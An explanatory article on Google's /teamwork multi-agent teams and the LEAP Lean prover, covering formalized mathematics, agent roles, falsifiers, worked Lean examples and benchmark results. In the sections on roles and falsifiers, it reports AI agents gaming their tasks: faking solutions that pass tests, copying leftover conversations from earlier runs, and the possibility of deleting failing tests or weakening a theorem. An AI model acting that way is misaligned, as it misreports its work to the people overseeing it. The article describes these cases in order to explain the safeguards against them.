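# Mathematics from Google's /teamwork agent teams: classic theorems checked by computer and open problems

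## What Google reported, and what a computer-checked proof is

In a Google Research post of 13 November 2026, *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*, vice president Vahab Mirrokni announced results from /teamwork. This feature of Antigravity, Google's software for programming with AI, sets a team of AI agents to work on a single long task. The results span mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering. "All of this work is done in collaboration with human experts," Mirrokni wrote, adding that people outside Google could now use the same tools.

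The mathematics includes a computer-checked proof of the Weil conjectures, statements about how many solutions certain equations have, which mathematicians finished proving in the 1970s. *谷歌宣布扩展Antigravity多智能体系统，其Teamwork-LEAP完成韦伊猜想形式化* (2026), a very short item on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, credits the work to Teamwork-LEAP, which combines /teamwork with LEAP. LEAP is a Google method for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the item, the result was 1.8 million lines of Lean and took about 28,800 calls, presumably to the underlying models. The item carries a notice that an AI wrote it from third-party data, so these two figures deserve less trust than the report that the proof was completed.

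Much of the rest of the announcement concerns other fields. A group of 30 agents worked out the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, and its first answer was exactly right 95 percent of the time, according to 郑 (2026), in *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, describes two software projects. In one, the agents rewrote most of the core of an operating system, some 800,000 lines, in two weeks. In the other, they rewrote a video decoder and made it 20 to 30 percent faster. Both projects ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that had opened to the general public a month before, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Not all the mathematics can be credited to Argon. An earlier batch of results came from a smaller model, and for the Weil conjectures 金融界 mentions only several Gemini models, without versions.

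That earlier batch dates from 31 August, when Google (2026) reported that Teamwork, as the company then called the feature, had solved seven open problems with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The problems came from leading venues such as FOCS, a conference on theoretical computer science, and JMLR, a journal of machine learning. Google's summary names four of them. With the November theorem added, the list runs:

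- The Weil conjectures (November): a known proof, translated into Lean.
- Knuth's Cycles Conjecture (August): an open problem, solved with proofs of more than 40 pages and checked in Lean.
- Sparse convex optimization (August): an open problem about minimizing bowl-shaped functions with solutions that are mostly zeros.
- Quantization of language models (August): provable guarantees for storing a model's numbers at lower precision.
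- Prefix-matrix factorizations (August): ways to split a matrix that computes running totals into a product of simpler ones.

This list omits Google Research's published proof of the three-dimensional Hadwiger covering conjecture, a geometry problem almost 70 years old, because that proof came from an experimental set-up on another model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Some coverage groups the proof with the /teamwork results, but 郑 notes that Google did not label it a standard /teamwork run.

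### Agents and Antigravity

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or open a file, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit is reached. Google's *Agente do Antigravity*, a documentation page for developers, describes an agent of this sort, which reasons, runs code, manages files and browses the web inside its own isolated Linux machine. In mathematics, an agent might write twenty lines of a proof, run the checker, get an error message about line twelve, rewrite that line and run the checker again.

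People direct such agents in Antigravity, which Google launched in November 2025, the same week as its model Gemini 3 Pro. AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity* (2025), a write-up of a launch-week talk by Kevin Hou, describes a code editor, a browser and an "Agent Manager" for directing and inspecting longer pieces of work. By May 2026, the emphasis had moved to teams of agents. In a post about Antigravity 2.0, Google (2026) described how agents built an operating system that could run the game FreeDoom, from the file system down to the keyboard driver. Google also distinguished work in which a person stays involved throughout from work that a person starts and then leaves alone.

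/teamwork is meant mostly for work that can run unattended. In August Google described "autonomous teams of AI agents" that collaborate and criticize one another over hours or days. This can be reconciled with Mirrokni's remark about human experts, because a team can run for days unattended after a mathematician has chosen the problem and before another mathematician reads the answer. In 郑's account, a person and a lead agent settle the goal, the scope and the conditions for acceptance before the team starts. Neither the August description nor Mirrokni's remark is precise enough to show how much of the mathematics came from people.

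A team of agents that works unattended for days needs a way to detect its mistakes. Google relies on automatic checks that can reject an agent's work, which it calls falsifiers. Cornelißen lists test suites, simulators and hardware counters that measure speed. For mathematics, Google uses Lean as the falsifier.

### A theorem in Lean, line by line

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), its chief architect, stresses that code and proofs share the same language, with no translation between them. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura released Lean as open-source code in 2013, and for several years after 2015 the only other contributor was Sebastian Ullrich, a visiting master's student.

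To formalize a theorem is to write its statement and its proof in a language like this, so that a computer can check them. Take the schoolbook fact that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4 the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and 4 × 5 / 2 is 10 as well. In the current version, Lean 4, the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_first (n : ℕ) :
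    2 * (∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i) = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that volunteers have already written in Lean. Another set of slides on de Moura's website, *Lean*, subtitled *Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science*, puts it at more than 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines, from over 750 contributors. Without Mathlib, even this small proof would have to begin by defining what a sum over a range of numbers is. (The 1.8 million lines for the Weil conjectures come close to the size of the whole library.)

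The next two lines are the statement. They name the theorem `sum_first` and introduce `n`, a natural number (type `ℕ`, which starts at 0 in Lean). `Finset.range (n + 1)` is the collection 0, 1, ..., n, and `∑` adds up its members. The Lean version doubles the left-hand side instead of dividing the right-hand side by two as the schoolbook formula does. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, and avoiding it makes the proof cleaner. The proof begins after `:= by`.

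The proof goes by induction: show that the formula holds for 0, then show that if it holds for some number k it must also hold for k + 1. The line `| zero => simp` deals with 0, where both sides simplify to 0. The line `| succ k ih =>` opens the step from k to k + 1 and gives the name `ih` (for "induction hypothesis") to the assumption that the formula holds for k. Then `rw` rewrites the left-hand side three times. `Finset.sum_range_succ`, a theorem from Mathlib, splits off the last term of the sum, k + 1. `mul_add` multiplies out the bracket. `ih` replaces the doubled sum up to k by k(k + 1). What remains to prove is

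k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2),

which is plain algebra, and `ring` does plain algebra.

The commands `simp`, `rw` and `ring` are small programs that can have bugs, and Lean's design allows for that. Each command has to produce part of a fully spelled-out proof, and a separate core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. If a bug in `ring` produced a wrong step, the kernel would reject it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an agent wrote the proof, which is why Lean makes a good falsifier. The kernel is small so that experts can inspect it, and de Moura points out that Lean can also export proofs for independent programs to check.

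The keyword `sorry` lets an author postpone a proof. If it replaces the last two lines of the example, Lean still accepts the file but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. The same warning appears beside a theorem on the public leaderboard that Lean's website runs for AI systems. A long argument can start as a skeleton of intermediate statements, each with `sorry` in place of its proof, and people or agents can fill the gaps one at a time. A finished proof must contain no `sorry`. It should also add no axioms of its own, because Lean accepts axioms without proof, and a careless or dishonest author could simply declare the theorem to be one. Projects therefore mention both conditions when they describe a completed formalization. For example, 郑 reports that the Lean version of the Hadwiger proof has no `sorry` and no custom axioms.

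Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, distinguishes a proof from the statement it is supposed to establish. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the Lean statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what the mathematicians meant. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has put into Lean, warns readers to check this.

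### Discovering, reproducing and formalizing

Headlines tend to use "prove" for several different achievements. In its headline, *Google usa agentes de IA para provar teoremas matemáticos e reescrever códigos* (Fraga, 2026) describes Google's agents as proving mathematical theorems, but the summary underneath describes them as formalizing proofs.

Discovery means proving something that nobody had proved before. Google claims this for the seven problems of August. Formalization means turning a proof that already exists on paper into a version that Lean accepts, as in the work on the Weil conjectures. Reproduction falls between the two and means proving a known theorem without working from the known argument. It adds no theorem to mathematics, but it is evidence of ability. It is hard to establish because a language model's training data may well include the original proof.

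A finished Lean file does not show which of these took place, because the kernel checks a translated proof and an original one in the same way. For the benchmark behind Lean's leaderboard, the organizers want hard problems that are usually not open, and they prefer ones with a publicly available solution. A system gets the same score whether it follows the published solution or finds its own. A project can also combine discovery and formalization. For Knuth's problem, Google reported both a new proof and a check of it in Lean.

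What the check adds depends on whether the result is new or long accepted. A new proof may be wrong. Xena describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code, and three of the papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error. A Lean proof of the main theorem in each would very likely have exposed the error before publication. When experts have accepted a theorem for decades, almost nobody expects the check to show that it is false.

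Mathematicians still call some theorems conjectures out of habit, long after they were proved. Examples are the Weil conjectures and the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. A report that agents have "verified the Weil conjectures" can therefore sound as if they had been unproved until November 2026.

Some formalizations began with doubts about a proof. According to the Simons Foundation, Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, asked Lean's users to validate a complicated new proof, which they did in 2021. The reasons for formalizing an old theorem, such as the Poincaré conjecture, are different. Perelman's three very compressed preprints came to fewer than 70 pages, and John Morgan and Gang Tian later took more than 500 pages to write the argument out properly. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the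 Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) follows their book and adds steps that no human author would bother to print. The formalizer has to supply whatever the written proof skips. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models reason well in ordinary mathematical prose but struggle to produce proofs a machine can check.

A classic theorem is also a fair test of a system because it is known to be true. If agents fail to formalize a proof that is known to work, the cause may be the agents, the library or a gap in the write-up.

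The by-products of a large formalization can matter more than the theorem, because others can reuse its correct definitions to state new results with less work. Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions that modern researchers take for granted. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state in Lean.

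## How a /teamwork agent team is organised

A /teamwork run begins when the user and a lead agent agree on the goal, the scope and the conditions for acceptance. According to 郑, this produces a written brief, and the rest of the team starts only after the user has reviewed and confirmed it. For a theorem, the brief might give the exact statement to prove, the published results the agents may use, and the requirement that Lean accept the finished proof without any `sorry`.

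### The roles

Once the user confirms the brief, the Sentinel hands the project to the Orchestrator. The Sentinel writes no code and makes no technical decisions. The Orchestrator splits the task into milestones and works out which depend on others. It sends out Explorers, which study the problem but may not change any files, and Workers, which write the code or the proof. A Critic looks for errors in the Workers' reasoning, and a Challenger looks for counterexamples and extreme cases where a result fails. An Auditor checks the record of what the agents did. At the end, a Success Auditor tests the whole product against the acceptance criteria.

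Google's May 2026 post about the first public version confirms most of these roles. It lists a Reviewer but no Challenger or Success Auditor.

| Role | Google, May 2026 | 郑, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Puts the user's request in order, starts the Orchestrator, supervises the run | Passes the confirmed brief to the Orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Sets milestones, assigns agents, combines their reports | Also maps which milestones depend on which |
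| Explorer | Reads requirements and logs, writes a strategy | Does read-only research |
| Worker | Writes the code and runs the tests | Carries out the plan |
| Reviewer | Checks design, unusual cases and how parts fit together | Not mentioned |
| Critic | Attacks the solution with hostile tests | Checks reasoning and implementation |
| Challenger | Not mentioned | Looks for counterexamples and failures in extreme cases |
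| Auditor | Looks for faked solutions | Checks the record of the run |
| Success Auditor | Not mentioned | Makes the final check from end to end |

Google seems to have redistributed existing jobs more than it added new ones. The Challenger now does the hostile testing that the Critic did in May, and the Critic does much of what the Reviewer did. A dedicated agent now does the final check, which used to be the Auditor's job.

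Each name stands for a type of agent, and a run can have many of each. In the May demonstration, 93 agents shared seven roles. They all ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the roles had different goals and constraints. Google's prompts for the whole team came to many thousands of lines. A Critic that has not seen an argument before may notice a gap that the Worker missed. But if the model tends to make a certain mistake, a Critic may also tend to overlook that mistake, and adding more Critics would not help much.

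The Auditor has the narrower job of examining the code for faked solutions, whether or not the output is correct. Google added it because language models sometimes produce them when a task is too hard. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the only test uses the list 3, 1, 2, a Worker could write a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 and passes the test. In the May version, the Sentinel could not report success to the user until the Auditor had made a last check.

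### What passes between the agents

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window fills with instructions, files, error messages and its own earlier attempts, and no single agent can hold all of this in a run that lasts days. Well before the window is full, the model may return to an approach that another agent has already refuted, because abandoned ideas sit next to current ones.

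For this reason the agents hand over project files instead of the whole conversation. The files hold the goals, the plan, the progress so far, the dependencies and the results of checks. Each agent gets only the files and tools its task requires. According to Cornelißen, this is meant to stop the context from drifting over several days. An agent proving a lemma (an intermediate result) might receive the lemma's statement, the statements of earlier lemmas it may use, and access to Lean, but not the failed attempts at those earlier lemmas.

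This problem affects the Orchestrator most, because it follows the entire project. In the May version, it counts the agents it has started. When the count reaches a limit, the Orchestrator writes the complete state of the project into handover files, stops its background tasks and starts a successor with the same goals and permissions. The successor reads the files and continues the work, and the old Orchestrator shuts down. Over a long run, "the Orchestrator" is therefore a series of agents. Anything that one of them fails to write down is lost to the next, so even a one-line note such as "lemma 5 fails for n = 2" could save days of work.

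Files also help to detect agents that have stopped. Agents record their progress in files, and a scheduled job checks when each file last changed. If that was too long ago, the Sentinel shuts the agent down and starts a replacement. This works for an agent that hangs while compiling a program, but not for one that keeps working on a hopeless approach, because its progress file stays up to date.

The many files a team writes can get in the user's way. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the feature had put dozens of text files directly in the working directory and asked for an option to send them to a separate folder.

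Agents can cheat by using files they should not have. When Google's agents first produced a complete operating system, they finished suspiciously fast. The company found that they had consulted conversations from earlier runs, which its staff had forgotten to clear. Google added safeguards, and a fresh run also succeeded. A similar leak would be serious in mathematics, because a team could copy a proof left in the workspace by an earlier run and appear to have found it. Limits on what each agent can open keep the context short and make it easier to believe that a result is the team's own.

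### Falsifiers and the conditions for acceptance

In a long proof, one early mistake can ruin everything that depends on it. Suppose that a proof has thirty steps and that each has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole proof is right is then

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. If checks caught nine in ten of the errors and the agents corrected them, each step would be right 99.5 percent of the time. The whole proof would then be right about 86 percent of the time. These numbers are made up, but they show why a team that works through dozens of steps has to check each one before it builds on it.

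Critics and Challengers do part of this checking, but they are language models and can be wrong. A Worker's persuasive prose might convince them, but it cannot affect the result from a falsifier such as Lean. Because the falsifier can check which solutions work, it is practical to have several agents try different ones in parallel.

Some falsifiers give agents more information than others. In August, Google reported that a team had built a processor simulator whose timing was within 0.71 percent of real hardware. With a measurement like this, agents can see how far off they are and whether their last change helped. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and its error messages show where the proof broke down but not whether it was nearly finished.

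A falsifier also guarantees only the properties it measures. When agents rewrote Google's video decoder, their first version matched the original's output bit for bit but took four times as long to run. Cornelißen reports that the rewrite became faster than the original only after the agents received a speed target and tools that show where a program spends its time.

The brief includes the conditions for acceptance so that a Worker cannot make its task easier by changing them later. Otherwise, a Worker writing software could delete a failing test, and one working in Lean could replace the theorem with a weaker one of the same name, whose valid proof the kernel would accept. 郑 lists altered tests and empty shells of programs among the things the rules forbid.

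Fixing the conditions in advance suits a classic theorem, whose statement has been settled for decades, better than it suits open-ended research. Google conceded in May that complex software projects always start from somewhat vague specifications, and that some difficulties become visible only after work has begun. Similarly, mathematicians often work out which theorem they should be proving while attempting a different one.

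### Patterns and verification modes

A pattern is Google's preset for a team doing one kind of work. It fixes the roles, what each agent may do, what the team must deliver at each stage, and what happens if a stage fails. /teamwork chooses the pattern to fit the task, and the Orchestrator then runs the project within it. 郑 names three patterns: Distributed Coding, for software spread over many files; Iterative Coding, for code whose parts are so closely connected that almost any change affects the rest; and Long Proof, for mathematical research.

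Long Proof has to deal with steps that depend on one another. A new lemma can change the whole route to the theorem, and a false lemma invalidates every later step that used it. Conditions for each stage can specify when other agents may start to rely on a lemma. Fallback steps can specify what to do when a lemma fails, such as looking for another proof, proving something weaker, or going back to an earlier fork in the argument. They also help when an agent keeps working on a hopeless approach, which the check on progress files misses.

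Google has given more detail about Rewrite, a pattern for moving large programs from one programming language to another. According to Cornelißen, the agents may start on a module only when the modules it depends on compile, so they cannot fill the gaps with placeholders. The translated code must then pass the original tests, unaltered. A Lean proof does not have to be built in this order, because the placeholder `sorry` lets one agent use a lemma while another is still trying to prove it. This saves time if the lemma is true but wastes time if it is false, so the project files have to record which lemmas have been proved.

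/teamwork also has three verification modes, which govern how much a team may borrow:

- Development allows the ordinary reuse of existing code.
- Demo restricts the use of outside code for the central part of the task.
- Benchmark requires the team to write its own implementation and applies strict checks.

The difference is large for an operating system, because a team that may reuse code freely could start from one of the many small systems that students and hobbyists have published. 郑 describes the modes in terms of code, and their meaning for proofs is less clear. Agents should be able to use Mathlib when they formalize a modern theorem, but a ban on copying the central argument would distinguish reproduction from formalization. It would therefore be useful to know which mode was used for each mathematical result.

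### One lemma, from proposal to acceptance

The following run is invented, as an illustration of how the parts fit together. The brief asks for a Lean proof of an old theorem about Pythagorean triples, which are positive whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy x² + y² = z². If x, y and z have no common factor and x is even, the theorem says, then there are whole numbers m and n such that

x = 2mn, y = m² − n², z = m² + n².

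For x = 4, y = 3 and z = 5, these are m = 2 and n = 1. Mathlib already contains this theorem, so proving it doesn't require a team of agents, but it is small enough to follow.

An Explorer suggests a route. The equation x² + y² = z² can also take the form

(x/2)² = (z − y)/2 × (z + y)/2.

If both factors on the right are squares, call them n² and m². Their sum is z, the second minus the first is y, and x/2 is mn, which is what the theorem requires. The Orchestrator therefore sets a milestone: prove that if the product of two natural numbers is a square, each of them is a square. The main theorem becomes a second milestone that depends on this lemma. A Worker writes the lemma in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

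```lean
theorem left_is_square (a b c : ℕ)
    (h : a * b = c ^ 2) : ∃ d, a = d ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

In words, if a times b is the square of c, then a is the square of some d. The lemma mentions only a because the same result for b follows by swapping a and b.

While the Worker looks for a proof, a Challenger writes a short program that tries small numbers. It finds that 2 × 0 = 0², although 2 is not a square. The Worker could exclude zero, but the program also finds that 2 × 8 = 4², so the lemma would still be false. The Orchestrator rejects it, records the counterexample in the project files and marks the main theorem as blocked.

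With Lean alone, an agent could have spent days trying to settle this. Lean would have rejected every attempted proof, and a rejected attempt looks much the same whether a lemma is false or just hard to prove.

For the second attempt, the Orchestrator gives another Explorer the lemma, the counterexample and the main theorem. This Explorer reports that 2 and 8 come from the triple 6, 8, 10, since (10 − 6)/2 = 2 and (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The numbers in that triple share the factor 2, and the main theorem excludes such triples. The lemma only has to cover numbers a and b with no common factor, which Lean calls `Coprime`:

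```lean
theorem left_is_square (a b c : ℕ) (hab : Nat.Coprime a b)
    (h : a * b = c ^ 2) : ∃ d, a = d ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

This version is true, but whoever uses the lemma must now show that (z − y)/2 and (z + y)/2 have no common factor, so the Orchestrator adds a milestone for that. The argument is short. A prime that divided both would also divide their sum, z, and their difference, y, and therefore x.

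A new Worker proves the corrected lemma. A prime that divides a does not divide b, so it occurs in a as often as in c², which is an even number of times. Lean rejects the first draft because the argument fails for a = 0. The Worker handles that case separately (0 is the square of 0), and Lean accepts the proof.

When the other milestones are complete, a Critic compares the Lean version of the main theorem with the wording of the brief. The Auditor confirms from the record that no agent has changed the statement. The Success Auditor then runs Lean on the entire project from a clean start and checks that no `sorry` or extra axioms remain.

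### From the operating system to the November version

Google first showed the design in public on 19 May 2026, with the operating system that could run FreeDoom. The 93 agents made 15,314 calls to the model, an average of about 165 each. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) puts the running time at 12 hours, which would mean a call about every three seconds, but Google's own post doesn't give a running time.

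The run used more than 2.6 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The average call used about 170,000, roughly the length of a long novel. About 339 million of the tokens were fresh input. The rest were the model's output, its reasoning, and cached text that it had already processed. At Google's prices for developers, the run would have cost $916.92.

The operating system was built from a single prompt, with no corrections from a person. It worked but was basic, lacking arithmetic with decimals, hardware acceleration and isolation between programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model from Google's more powerful line, had failed at the same task. Google itself noted that the model might have been repeating what it had seen in training, since many undergraduates build simple operating systems and plenty of examples are public.

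To answer this, Google had the agents reproduce AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The agents wrote the training software, trained a small version for a 9×9 board and built an application that lets a person play against it. This task is harder and more convincing, but it does not remove the doubt, because AlphaZero also has public imitations. Open problems in mathematics, which Google turned to in August, are a better test in this respect.

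The May post describes one general team, built from features that Antigravity already offered to everyone, such as parallel agents and scheduled tasks. It doesn't mention patterns or verification modes. Google called the command /teamwork-preview, and the name lasted for months. *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)*, a Google documentation page from before the November release, still uses it. The model changed from Gemini 3.5 Flash in May to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August and the Gemini 4 models in November.

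By then there were two systems related to /teamwork. One, /boost, is a lighter loop of solving and checking for everyday programming. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes the other, a group of named agents that coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work. A message board lets any agent address all the others, whereas /teamwork sends assignments through the Orchestrator and keeps the project's state in files.

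### Who can use it, and what it costs

At first only subscribers to Google AI Ultra, at $200 a month, could use the command. Google warned that even they would use up their weekly allowance within a couple of tasks, or perhaps halfway through the first, and advised them to buy extra credits. If the allowance ran out, the team would stop, and the user could buy more credits and tell it to continue. The agents worked on the user's own computer, which had to stay awake while they ran. Varun Mohan, of the Antigravity team, later opened the preview to every paid plan, again warning that it used many tokens.

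Since 13 November people outside Google have been able to run /teamwork with Gemini 4 models. According to Cornelißen, Google did not say which subscription this requires, and Antigravity's price list did not include the command. Antigravity itself is free within tight limits, and companies pay from $30 per user a month. Google is also letting 10,000 academic researchers apply for six months of free access to the highest tier. Not everything behind the November results was available at once. Rewrite was "soon to be available", and other patterns were to follow over the next few weeks.

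Google gave no token or dollar costs for the November software projects. For the mathematics, the only clue to the cost is the 28,800 calls that 金融界 reported for the Weil conjectures. At the operating system's rate of about six cents a call, the proof would have cost roughly $1,700. The true figure could easily be ten times as high, because the price of a call depends on the model and on how much text it processes. The $917 for the operating system covers one successful run, but not the run in which the agents cheated or the work of writing the prompts.

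## How LEAP turns a written proof into Lean code

LEAP (LLM-in-Lean Environment Agentic Prover) is the part of Google's system that writes Lean. It runs on ordinary language models with no extra training on formal proofs, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro in Kung and colleagues' experiments. Many earlier systems relied on models specialised for Lean, because general models did badly at it.

Kung and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro translates written proofs into Lean, using 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Given a correct written proof and 128 tries per problem, the model produced a valid translation for only 7 of the 60. It also solved 7 without the written proofs. Knowing the argument made almost no difference, so the obstacle must be writing a long piece of Lean without a single mistake. With LEAP, the model doesn't have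 to do this in one go.

### Goals, sketches and the proof graph

People who formalize a large proof rarely write it from top to bottom. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, works from a blueprint, a readable outline that links each statement to its Lean version and shows which statements depend on which. LEAP writes its own blueprint and extends it as it works.

LEAP starts from a theorem already stated in Lean, which becomes the first goal. It begins by trying to prove each goal directly. The model writes an argument in prose, translates it into code and submits the code to Lean. If Lean reports errors, the model revises the code, and it can search Mathlib for theorems that might help.

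If the direct attempt fails, LEAP divides the goal. The model plans how the goal would follow from several smaller lemmas, and then turns the plan into a sketch, a Lean file that proves the goal from the lemmas and leaves the lemmas themselves as `sorry`. In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
prove(goal):
    if the graph already has a proof of goal: return success
    read goal, its dependencies and related lemmas from the graph

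    # direct proof
    write an informal proof and translate it into Lean
    repeat up to a fixed number of times:
        if Lean accepts the code: record the proof; return success
        revise the code, using the errors and a search of Mathlib

    # division into lemmas
    repeat until the search budget runs out:
        write an informal blueprint that proposes smaller lemmas
        write a sketch: goal proved from the lemmas, lemmas left as sorry
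        if Lean rejects the sketch,
           or the reviewer finds the lemmas unhelpful,
           or the sketch would make the graph circular:
               start again with a revised or different plan
        add the sketch and its lemmas to the graph
        if prove(lemma) succeeds for every lemma the sketch uses:
            record the proof; return success
    return failure
```

A goal may have several sketches, and LEAP needs to complete only one of them by proving all its lemmas. Computer scientists call this structure an AND-OR graph. It must have no cycles, or LEAP could "prove" A from B and B from A. The graph stores each lemma once, so two distant parts of a proof can share it. A blueprint may also include lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need, in case a later sketch needs them.

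Lean accepts a sketch even if it derives the goal from a lemma that is false or just as hard to prove. The reviewer, a language model, therefore judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal, and likely to lead to a full proof. If they aren't, LEAP backs up and tries another plan. The search is depth-first, so LEAP follows one branch to its end before it turns to the next.

### A small theorem, divided twice

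Take the claim that if a and b are odd whole numbers, then 16 divides a⁴ − b⁴. For a = 3 and b = 1 the difference is 80, which is 5 × 16. A strong model would probably prove this at the first attempt, but suppose that it fails and LEAP has to divide the goal. The blueprint uses the factorization

a⁴ − b⁴ = (a² − b²)(a² + b²).

It is enough to show that 8 divides the first factor and 2 divides the second:

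```lean
import Mathlib

lemma diff_sq (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    8 ∣ a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 := by
  sorry

lemma sum_sq (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    2 ∣ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem fourth_powers (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    16 ∣ a ^ 4 - b ^ 4 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := diff_sq a b ha hb
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := sum_sq a b ha hb
  use k * m
  calc a ^ 4 - b ^ 4 = (a ^ 2 - b ^ 2) * (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) := by ring
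    _ = 16 * (k * m) := by rw [hk, hm]; ring
```

The theorem itself contains no `sorry`. Lean accepts the sketch, the reviewer approves it, and the two lemmas enter the graph as new goals.

LEAP takes `diff_sq` first and tries a direct proof. If a = 2m + 1 and b = 2n + 1, then

a² − b² = 4(m² + m − n² − n).

The draft leaves the rest to `omega`, a Lean command for whole-number arithmetic, and Lean returns the error "omega could not prove the goal". The command treats m² as an unknown unrelated to m, and without that connection the claim is false. The formula gives a factor of 4, but the draft doesn't show why there should be another factor of 2. The model tries other commands, which fail for the same reason.

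After the last permitted revision, LEAP divides `diff_sq` as well. The new plan needs only one lemma, that the square of an odd number is always one more than a multiple of 8:

```lean
lemma odd_sq (a : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) : ∃ k, a ^ 2 = 8 * k + 1 := by
  sorry

lemma diff_sq (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    8 ∣ a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := odd_sq a ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := odd_sq b hb
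  exact ⟨k - m, by rw [hk, hm]; ring⟩
```

For `odd_sq`, write a = 2n + 1 again, so that a² = 4n(n + 1) + 1. One of the neighbours n and n + 1 is even, so their product is even, and this is the missing factor of 2. A search of Mathlib finds the fact about neighbours under the name `Int.even_mul_succ_self`, and the direct proof takes three lines:

```lean
  obtain ⟨n, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self n
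  exact ⟨k, by linear_combination 4 * hk⟩
```

This completes `diff_sq` too. When LEAP turns to `sum_sq`, the graph already contains a proof of `odd_sq`. With a² = 8k + 1 and b² = 8m + 1, the sum is 2(4k + 4m + 1), and a direct proof succeeds. The finished graph looks like this:

```
fourth_powers
  └─ first sketch (needs both lemmas)
       ├─ diff_sq
       │    └─ second sketch ──> odd_sq
       └─ sum_sq ── direct proof ──> odd_sq
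```

LEAP's own output follows the same scheme with harder mathematics. One of the Olympiad-style problems starts from an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, ..., where c₀ is not zero. The task is to show that for some k the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + ... + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k different real roots. LEAP's sketch chooses a k larger than K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and uses four lemmas. Three cover routine details, and the fourth, which contains the main mathematical argument, shows that if the polynomial had k different real roots, k could be at most K.

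LEAP wrote a separate blueprint for that lemma. For each root, the blueprint multiplies cₖ by all the other roots. The squares of the resulting k numbers add up to K, by the standard formulas connecting roots and coefficients. The product of the numbers is a nonzero integer, so the product of their squares is at least 1. The average of non-negative numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so the average of the squares is also at least 1, and their sum K is at least k. The blueprint deliberately avoids fractions such as the reciprocals of the roots, although using them would be more natural on paper. It breaks the argument into seven further lemmas, including the inequality about averages.

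### Results on competition problems

Kung and colleagues first tested LEAP on the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the median score was 2 out of 120. They supplied the 12 problems as Lean statements and allowed two complete runs per problem. LEAP solved all 12. Without LEAP, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of them in 128 separate tries per problem.

Two other systems, from Axiom and Numina, had also solved all 12. LEAP's solutions took 822 minutes in total, against 2,682 for Axiom's and 3,889 for Numina's. The quickest problem took LEAP 13 minutes and the slowest about two hours. LEAP used about 28 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what the 93 agents used on their operating system. Problem A5 alone accounted for 10 million. Axiom reported 105 million for the whole set. The systems run on different models and count tokens differently, so it's unclear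 from these figures how much of the difference is due to LEAP's design.

Since several systems now get full marks on the Putnam, the 60 Olympiad-style problems are a better test. Kung and colleagues call this set Lean-IMO-Bench. Half of the problems are "basic" and half "advanced", and they cover algebra, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. Lean experts wrote the formal statements by hand. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems:

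| System | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model trained for Lean, 128 tries | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 tries | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Hilbert, which combines the two models above | 11 | 2 | 22% |
| Numina's agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle, a closed system with parts specialised for Lean | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| Numina's agent with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 13 | 60% |
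| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 70% |

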